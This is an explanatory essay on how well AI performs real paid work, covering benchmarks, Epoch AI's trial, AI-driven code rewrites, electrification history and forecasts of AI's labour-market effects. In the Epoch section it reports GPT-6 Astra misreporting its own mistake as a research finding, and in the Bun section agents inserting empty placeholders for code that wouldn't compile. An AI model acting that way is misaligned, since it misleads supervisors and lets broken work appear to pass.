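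When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, nearly twice the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Better models may not explain the whole increase. The newer models also ran in a stronger *harness*, the software that gives a model tools and runs it step by step, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, reprinted by Human Progress as *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

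In autumn 2025, AI could apparently do either half of professional work or almost none of it, depending on the benchmark. One reason for the gap is that the benchmarks' tasks differ in size. A GDPval task includes all the necessary context in the request and requires a limited product. The median public task takes an expert 2.34 hours and has one reference file, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). A Remote Labor Index project requires a complete product that a client would pay for. Finance.ua's *GPT-5, Grok и Gemini не справились с реальными задачами фрилансеров* lists examples such as a 3D animation advertising headphones, and architectural plans plus a 3D model for a house made from a shipping container.

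A large project gives AI more chances to fail. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which have to be right, and AI gets each part right 83% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes 16% of projects (0.83¹⁰). At 93% per part, it completes 48%. A modest gain in reliability on each part can greatly increase the share of projects completed, and an AI that does most of each project well can still complete almost none.

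The two tests also cover different kinds of work. Many freelance projects involve video, 3D design or architecture, and Dan Hendrycks, one of the index's creators, blamed part of the early failure on weak visual skills. Nobody has run the two tests on the same projects, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from project size and how much from the type of work.

Both tests leave out an important part of most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole digital profession. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. They also found that a model performed worse when given less context.

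### Tests with messier material

Newer tests make AI find the context for itself. AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 91 tasks drawn from projects that would take people weeks. The facts needed are scattered across thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources.

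GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields where very capable AI would be especially valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. One task simulates the takeover of a snack company, and the AI has to find the facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that when GDPx launched on 2 November, the best model passed 12% of the work and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters blocked some models on cybersecurity and biology tasks, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to ability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead.

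Agents' Last Exam is a benchmark that covers 55 occupations. Its tasks are projects that experts had already completed, adapted so that a program can grade them, according to *AI #172*. In July 2026 AI could complete about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since raised the record, but on a measure that gives partial credit, so its gain can't be added to the one-in-four figure.

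| Test | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A complete brief, usually with files | At least as good as a professional's version | 47.6% (2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A past project with gradable results | Task completed | About 25% (July 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A whole freelance project | At least as good as the paid freelancer's product | 16.1% (July 2026) |
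| GDPx | A simulated workplace | Task passed | 12% (2 November 2026) |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of scattered files | Every criterion met | 3% (June 2026) |

All of these scores predate Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they probably understate what AI can do today. A nearly finished product also counts as a failure, although it may save a professional hours. In a test from April 2026, about 500 current and former investment bankers helped to assess AI on tasks that junior bankers do. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* reports that none of the AI's outputs was fit to send to a client. Thirteen per cent needed light edits, 19% moderate ones and 41% a major rework, while 27% were unusable. Even so, more than half of the bankers said they would use AI's work as a starting point.

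### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI has tested models on its employees' work and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that each met an average of 65% of the criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

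Meeting 65% of the criteria saves less than 65% of the labour, because the remaining criteria tend to be the hard ones. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which would have misled a supervisor who read only the conclusion.

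In November, Hong reported that none of the six models in another round, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Epoch is a small research organisation whose work may be harder to automate than typical office work, but the result fits the low success rates OpenAI and Google have recorded on their own internal tasks.

AI is still getting better at some real tasks. When an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

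### Rewriting very large programs

AI has done far better on some software projects much larger than anything in these tests. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and that the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests within 11 days. The AI's work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

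If Sumner is right, one person did in 11 days what would otherwise have taken roughly 700 working days. The comparison is his own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. However, the programmer Willison (2026) inspected his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found good evidence that it already ran on the new version of Bun.

The work still required a lot of skilled supervision. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, had it write them down and read them over, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. Early on, the copies disrupted one another's unsaved work, and later they put empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't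 compile. Each time, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Bun's tests, which make over a million separate checks, were just as important, because the team could run them unchanged on the new version. The tests did not catch everything, and the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. It also removed 128 old ones.

Smaller projects need supervision too. In *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* (2026), an engineer at GitHub, the code-sharing company, reports that work with AI agents added nearly 29,000 lines of code across 345 files in less than three days. The engineer finds that agents are very good at well-scoped problems but need guidance on complex ones, so the engineer explains assumptions at length and has the agent plan before it writes code.

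In *Grit*, Chacon describes a similar translation of Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The translation passes all the original's tests. In a translation, the old program specifies almost exactly what the new one must do, and the tests reveal most mistakes. Few office tasks come with such a specification or such tests. These projects are therefore good evidence of how much AI can do when the goal is clear and the work is easy to check, but weak evidence about work where someone must first decide the goal.

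AI can also build large programs without an original to copy. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. The system was a prototype, which has to meet a much lower standard than software that millions of people depend on.

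### Which limits would remain?

Even if AI models never changed, some of their weaknesses would shrink as people learned to supervise them, but fixing the others would require better models.

A firm that needs the right answer every time still has to check AI's work. On a test of financial analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, IBTimes UK reports. If every question were equally hard, its success rate on a single attempt would be about 91% (0.91⁵ is about 0.625). Because some questions are harder than others, the actual average is between 62.5% and 91%.

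Whether checking pays depends on how long it takes. Let H be the hours an expert needs to do a task alone, R the hours needed to check the AI's attempt, and w the chance that the attempt is good enough. If the expert checks one attempt and redoes the task by hand when it fails, the average time is

R + (1 − w) · H,

which is less than H only if w is greater than R/H. For a seven-hour task that takes an hour to check, AI has to succeed more than 14% of the time. At a success rate of 48%, the expert's average time falls to 4.6 hours, and a second attempt after each failure would reduce it to 3.4. At 16%, it is 6.9 hours with one attempt and 6.8 with two, so AI saves almost nothing. Patwardhan and colleagues analysed similar arrangements and found potential savings of both time and money.

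The formula understates AI's usefulness because it leaves out the value of a flawed draft. It also overstates it by assuming that the expert notices every mistake and that a second attempt doesn't repeat the first one's error. Automatic tests can greatly reduce R in software, but they help much less with the errors that strong models made on AA-Briefcase, where the reviewer may have to read the same scattered files to notice what is missing. Reviewers can avoid repeating that work only if the model makes fewer of these errors.

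AI also learns little from doing a job. Hendrycks attributed the freelance failures partly to a lack of long-term memory, since an agent without it can't improve with experience as a new employee does. Written notes can partly make up for this. Sumner's agents all worked from the same translation guide, and when he corrected the instructions, every later agent benefited. But some skills are hard to write down. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. More notes would probably not have made the AI's chart simpler.

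Judgement is a related problem. Zvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful when the user can set up a task so that it requires little wisdom. A manager can do this by writing a detailed brief, but the manager is then doing the part of the job that AI can't. When experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research, it showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to Anthropic's findings, quoted in Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For example, it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. Experts can correct such errors, but novices might not recognise them, so today's models could help experts more with this kind of research.

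None of the tests above cover physical work, where AI is improving from a low base. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. One failure in 25 may be acceptable where a person or a second machine can catch the error. Factories can go further with today's models by standardising parts, fixing them in predictable positions and fencing off the robots. Homes and building sites can't be arranged this way, so robots there would need better models and probably better hardware.

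Even an AI that did computer work perfectly couldn't do most jobs alone. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that most jobs involve many tasks besides using a computer. Neither better tools nor a more intelligent model without a body could replace a nurse's visit or a negotiator's personal relationships.

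### Getting more from the same models

Changing a model's instructions or the software around it can improve results without changing the model itself. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to look at its documents as images before submitting them. The share of documents it inspected rose from 15% to 97%, serious formatting errors in slide decks fell from 86% to 64%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Kasper (2026) writes in *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* that coding agents' results also depend on the software that selects information for the model and carries out its commands. An adapted set-up produced a much larger gain for GPT-6.2 Astra, which got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's version of the same model for lawyers also beats the standard one on a test of legal work.

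Lower prices would make more tasks worth giving to AI. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' set of tests. That is cheap compared with a day of a lawyer's time but far too expensive for sorting emails. If running costs fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same task would cost about 41 cents after three years.

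Some users could save money immediately by switching to cheaper models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost. That comparison used Fable's most expensive setting, which makes Astra look better, but smaller models also come close to the best ones on some work. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of Astra on a coding test at a fifth of the cost.

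Cheaper AI could also be more accurate, because a firm could afford several attempts at each task. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 make four attempts and choose the best. This works only if a person or program can recognise a good result, so a client who can't judge legal arguments would gain little from having many to choose from.

Connecting AI to a company's files, email and software would give it context that people now have to type in. This could help a lot where missing information is the main obstacle, but GDPx and AA-Briefcase show that access alone is not enough. The models in those tests had the files and still overlooked important information. Companies could make the right information easier for both AI and employees to find by deleting outdated versions, recording decisions in one place and marking which documents are authoritative.

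Teams of agents offer a further gain, mostly in speed. They suit work that divides into many separate pieces, such as Bun's 1,448 files, much better than reasoning in which each step depends on the last. Reviewing agents add some accuracy. Sumner's reviewers, which saw only the new code and not the reasoning behind it, caught serious faults that the compiler had accepted. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding reviewers soon stops helping. The panel of nine AI models had a similar problem and was worth only about two independent votes.

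The largest gains may come from redesigning the work. In a hypothetical 40-hour job, ten hours go to steps whose results are easy to check. If AI does those steps and a person spends an hour checking them, the job takes 31 hours. If the firm then introduces templates and automatic checks that make another ten hours of steps just as easy to check, AI can do those too. With two hours of preparation and two hours of checking in total, the job takes 24 hours, so the same model saves 16 hours instead of nine.

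## How long do institutions take to adapt to a new technology?

A firm could redesign a single job within weeks, as in the example above. A whole industry usually needs decades to adapt, because old equipment still works, managers have to find out by trial what the new technology is good for, and many changes bring benefits only after suppliers, schools or lawmakers adapt too.

Economists call steam power, electricity and computers *general-purpose technologies* because most industries can use them and they keep improving for a long time. Much of their benefit comes from what users build around them, so it arrives late. The electric motor is the best-studied case.

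### The electric motor

An American factory of 1880 ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

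Factories probably began to use electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts, belts and factory layout. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms in this way.

In the 1890s some manufacturers tried *group drive*, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. This let them switch off idle groups and put departments where they liked. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of production, so it saved less than 1% of total costs.

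The big gains came from *unit drive*, which put a motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and change one department without stopping the others. It could also move into a lighter, single-storey building. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same machinery, floor space and number of workers. Those reports came from enthusiasts, so they probably describe the better cases.

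Engineers therefore knew by 1901 roughly what the motor could do for a factory, but its effect barely showed in national productivity for another two decades. The table combines Devine's figures with those in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) and *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990).

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
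|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next. *Total factor productivity* in manufacturing, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. This surge began about 36 years after a motor was first used in a factory.

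David remarks that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", echoing the economist Robert Solow's complaint about computers. David's own figures suggest a simpler explanation for 1900, which is that few factories or homes had electricity. The slow productivity growth after 1910 is more puzzling, because motors were spreading fast by then.

David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. Owners had little reason to tear down a factory that still worked. Electricity became cheap only after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced small plants. Many firms then built new factories during the investment boom of the 1920s, and these could use unit drive from the start. Employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial workers earned 50–70% more per hour, relative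 to prices, than a decade earlier.

Some of the surge would therefore have happened without the motor. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a shared cause, and the industries that electrified more also improved their use of capital more. Cheaper power or an earlier building boom would probably have shortened the 36 years.

### The productivity J-curve

Firms pay for a redesign before they benefit from it, and official statistics record the cost more fully than what the redesign produces. As a result, when a general-purpose technology arrives, measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, *The Productivity J-Curve*, 2021).

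Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces goods worth $100,000 a year. It takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its processes around AI. Each year of redesign raises the annual output of each production worker by $6,000, starting the following year.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced (measured output) | Value of the redesign, at cost | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
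| 0 | 0 | $10.0m | 0 | $10.0m |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| 2 | 10 | $9.5m | $1.0m | $10.5m |
| 3 | 0 | $11.2m | 0 | $11.2m |

If a statistician counts only goods, measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year. In the third year it rises by 17%, although total output grows by only 6%. The workers on the redesign were producing a better way of working, which was valuable but which the firm could not sell.

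Part of the later gain is also a return on the investment. If the $2 million redesign has to earn 10% a year and loses 20% of its value a year, it costs the firm $600,000 a year, half of the extra $1.2 million. If statisticians don't count the redesign as part of the firm's capital, they attribute the whole $1.2 million to productivity.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues used firms' stock market values to estimate the size of such unrecorded investment. After allowing for what firms had built around computer hardware and software, they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017. The estimate depends on investors having valued those firms correctly.

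The J-curve explains how AI could be useful without showing up in the statistics. But until measured output rises again, we can't tell whether this is happening, because a firm that wastes two years on a failed project has the same initial dip.

### How long other technologies took

One technology in one country is weak evidence for a forecast. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. They estimated the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, from the shape of the curve of its later use. The average lag was 45 years.

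Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention, by about four years for each decade later that a technology was invented. The average lag between invention and adoption was more than a century for steamships but about 15 years for personal computers and mobile phones.

AI has almost no lag on this measure, because people in most countries could open a chatbot within months of its release. But the measure covers only when a technology arrives, not how much people use it afterwards, and nearly all of the delay for AI is likely to come after arrival. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrives, while falling further behind in how intensively they use it.

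### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform society over decades.

They divide the development and spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and customs adapt. In slides with the same title, Narayanan illustrates this with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and early users make simple apps with it. Adaptation would mean software tailored to each person.

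Safety concerns slow some of these stages. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed account of the essay, repeats its example of a tool the company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital with that experience has good reason to test the next tool for longer.

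Regulation and organisation add delays. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate* that licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks AI may do, and that it is often unclear who is liable for its mistakes. Large firms also keep their data in dozens of old, incompatible systems. Institutions don't always change even when delay is harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

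The two also find that AI often speeds up steps that were not slowing the work down, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. In law and science, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each also has twice as many to answer.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow adoption is partly a recommendation. They want people to keep control of AI in high-stakes work, and some of the slowness they predict would result from that choice. A country that chose otherwise could move faster, at greater risk. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they also limit the argument to useful work, because people can use AI to cause harm without first reorganising a company.

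They have revised their position in several steps. In the 2025 guide, they accepted that instant access had probably sped up diffusion slightly. They thought AI was nowhere near improving itself, but admitted they would be more likely to be wrong if it did. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

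By November, Kapoor and Narayanan were setting up a research organisation, STABL, with their colleague Rishi Bommasani, partly to test for AI self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of AI's effects depends on how fast people and organisations change. They now put more weight on reform. For example, if clinical trials delay drugs that AI helped to find, they want to know how to make trials faster.

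If AI stayed at today's level, the exception for self-improvement would not apply, and electricity would be a better comparison. But a halt would also remove one cause of delay. A manager who expects a much better model in six months may put off rebuilding a process around the present one. Once models stopped changing, the only benefit of waiting would be lower prices, and what a firm had learned would stay useful for years.

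### What happened to the programmers' extra code

Much of the gain from using AI in software development is lost before it reaches users, even though software should be an easy case for adopting AI. Programmers already work on computers and need no licence, and AI does some of its best work in code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

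A simple formula shows how such a gap can arise. Let s be coding's share of the time that a release takes, and suppose coding becomes k times as fast while everything else stays the same. The number of releases then grows by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k).

A rise of 180% makes k equal to 2.8. Releases then grow by 30% if coding takes up about 36% of the time (s) and the rest goes to tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. With the same s, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. These figures are illustrative, because 180% is the top of the study's range and each release may now contain more. But they show why a better coding model alone would achieve little in a firm that changed nothing else.

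*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its developers to double output with AI. Output did double, measured in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they become part of the program. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

That result is better than 30%, but it concerns an earlier step, because a pull request still has to become part of a product that somebody wants. The order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller changes. And because undoing a change is a remedy for serious faults, the figure would not include milder ones.

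When developers make twice as many changes, their colleagues have twice as many to review. If each review takes half an hour, going from ten changes per developer a week to twenty raises each developer's reviewing time from five hours to ten, a quarter of a 40-hour week. The firm could avoid this by letting AI check low-risk changes and having people check the rest, but it would first have to decide which changes are low-risk and who is responsible for mistakes.

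Other professions have the same difficulty, usually without automatic tests to help. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people often still have to check all of its work. Faster drafting then leaves more work waiting for review. Factories similarly kept their old layout when they connected a motor to an existing line shaft.

### Why AI could spread faster

People can use AI with little new hardware. Factory owners often had to build new factories to get the full benefit of electric motors, while office workers can use AI on the computers they already have. Newman's *Lab vs. Life* cites a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years.

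Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparing computers with chatbots reveals little about how much people rely on either, because computers were expensive and chatbots are not. Their objection is fair, but low cost does remove one obstacle to adoption. The remaining obstacles in an office are old software, procedures and job descriptions. These don't wear out like a steam engine, so nothing forces a firm to replace them, but it can change them without borrowing money for construction.

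The second argument is about revenue. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes in *My AI Opinions* (2026) that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer makers' did at the same stage. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Customers don't pay that much out of curiosity alone. But revenue can come from a few heavy users or from pilot projects, so it shows that demand is strong, not that firms have reorganised.

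Unlike a motor, AI can also help with its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, special software and training courses. Alexander expects a sufficiently capable AI to connect itself to a firm's systems and plan staff training. Newman adds that AI might adapt to existing jobs, leaving employers less to restructure, and that bold early adopters could outcompete cautious firms.

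Tawil reports an experiment by researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Harvard in which randomly chosen start-ups received training on uses of AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This suggests that many firms are probably held back more by not knowing how to use AI than by the quality of the models. Hospitals and ministries can't expect a similar jump, because they have more old processes to replace than a start-up does. An industry may adapt fastest when new firms displace old ones, but new firms don't displace courts or tax offices.

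Alexander's *diffusion gap* is the time from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does at least half of them. In June 2026 he gave a 25% chance that the gap is under three years, a 25% chance that it is three to ten years, and a 50% chance that it is longer.

He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them, and shortens that estimate because AI has spread faster so far. Almost all the probability he gives to adaptation taking more than ten years comes from the chance that regulation slows it. He doesn't expect regulation to slow AI everywhere, since many jobs need no government approval and success in those would help AI win approval elsewhere. He notes that regulators have delayed self-driving taxis by only about five years.

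His estimate doesn't transfer directly to a world where AI stops at today's level. The gap he estimates begins when a system could do nine tenths of knowledge-work jobs, and present models are well short of that in the tests of paid work described above. His shortest gaps also depend on AI becoming superintelligent at organising its own spread. Without that, the chance of a gap under three years should be lower than 25%.

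His forecast is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the tone of the debate suggests, because he gives even odds to a delay of more than a decade. The LessWrong essay *ai is not normal technology* rejects their label but concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

### Trying AI and depending on it

Surveys of AI use give very different results depending on what they count. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe has tried AI, but that is far from the dependence of a firm whose work would stop or slow down badly without it.

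| Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American adults who had used generative AI | 40% | August 2024 |
| Americans who have tried a language model | More than half | Early 2026 |
| EU firms with at least ten staff that use any AI | 20% | 2025 |
| American employees whose workplace has integrated AI | 38% | Late 2025 |
| Workers worldwide who use generative AI daily | 14% | 2025 |
| Workers worldwide who use AI agents daily | 6% | 2025 |
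| Share of American work hours that involve generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 |

The EU figure comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which had found 13.5% a year earlier. The workplace figure comes from the polling firm Gallup, as reported in The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. The two figures for daily use come from a survey by the consultancy PwC, as reported in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*.

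The gap between trying AI and relying on it is widest in American data from August 2024, when two in five adults had used generative AI but it played a part in at most one work hour in 29. The share of hours has surely grown, though Todd, in scoring forecasts, put AI's share of work tasks at only 5.7% at the end of 2025.

Official surveys show little about how much firms depend on AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but Tawil points out that a yes or no doesn't show how, or how much. A law firm where one clerk uses AI to summarise emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its research around it. Surveys of professions have a similar flaw. In 2024 most American doctors used AI in some form, including for typing up dictated notes, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

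Even paying users can ignore the best tools they have. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their guide that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Use rose sharply within weeks once GPT-5 began to pick the model for them, which is an encouraging example of a product change speeding up adoption.

In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms reported no effect of AI on their productivity or employment, according to The Indian Express. But in a Wharton study of 801 executives, three quarters reported a positive return on their AI spending, according to Mint's *Here’s how long it will take for AI to reach its potential*. These findings can both be true, because a tool that costs little and saves a few people some time has a good return but hardly changes the whole firm's productivity. Executives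 who approved the spending may also judge it too favorably.

Most of these figures describe 2025 or earlier, so they don't reflect any effects of 2026 models. They do show that people don't automatically use AI more when it improves. Gallup's 38% barely changed between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, although frontier models improved quickly that year. One flat quarter isn't enough to show a plateau in adoption, but it fits the history of the motor, which engineers understood long before most factories had been rebuilt to use it.

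## What would happen to jobs and growth if AI stayed at today's level?

Suppose AI capabilities stop rising in December 2026, so that no later system can do anything that the best system of that month, used well, couldn't already do. Companies can still release models they are holding back, cut prices and build better products around existing models. Firms, schools and governments then have ten or twenty years to adapt.

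A freeze this strict is unlikely, but imagining one lets us separate the effects of better AI from the effects of using AI more. Many people who discuss a halt in AI progress imagine a looser freeze, which changes their answers.

### A disagreement from 2025

In May 2025, Patel interviewed Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic. Bricken argued that even if AI progress totally stalled, companies would automate white-collar tasks within five years, because the work is so valuable and data about it is easy enough to collect. Douglas agreed, and thought the existing algorithms could automate this work "provided you have enough of the right kinds of data".

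Douglas and Bricken's scenario assumes that algorithms stop improving but training continues. Companies keep recording how people do their jobs and teaching models to do the same, one task at a time if necessary. A strict freeze would rule this out, because a model that learned a new job would count as progress. Douglas and Bricken discussed automating tasks but did not estimate how many jobs would be lost.

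Patel (2025) wrote that if AI progress stalled then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. His main reason was that models don't learn from experience as employees do. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next. Claude 4 Opus could technically tidy up his podcast transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person improved with practice.

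Ryan Greenblatt replied that he also doubted there would be mass automation without further progress, but he thought AI was held back on most useful tasks less by its inability to learn than by being easily confused and bad at working independently. If he was right, progress since then has removed more of the obstacle than we would expect from Patel's argument.

All of them had much weaker systems in mind, such as Claude 4 Opus, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Even GPT-5, which came out two months after Patel's essay, had less than a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. Douglas and Bricken's claim is therefore easier to defend for today's AI than for the AI of 2025. Patel's reason still matters, because agents depend largely on written notes to carry lessons from one job to the next.

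Patel's 25% is also a very high ceiling. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) classifies 62% of American workers as having cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. A quarter of those would be about 16% of all jobs. In the paper's most extreme scenario, cognitive employment falls by 21.5% by 2030, which is still below Patel's ceiling.

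### Acemoglu's calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth in 2024. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which for small changes says

gain in total factor productivity = share of output from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks.

If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, for example, the whole economy becomes 0.5% more productive.

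Cunningham (2025) lists Acemoglu's inputs in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a comparison of 14 forecasts. Acemoglu assumed that AI could help with 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. He put the saving on labour at 27%. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The gain is then

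0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066,

or about 0.7% over ten years. His first draft gave 0.71%. He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and easy to judge, and he lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade. GDP rises more than productivity because firms also invest more when investment pays better.

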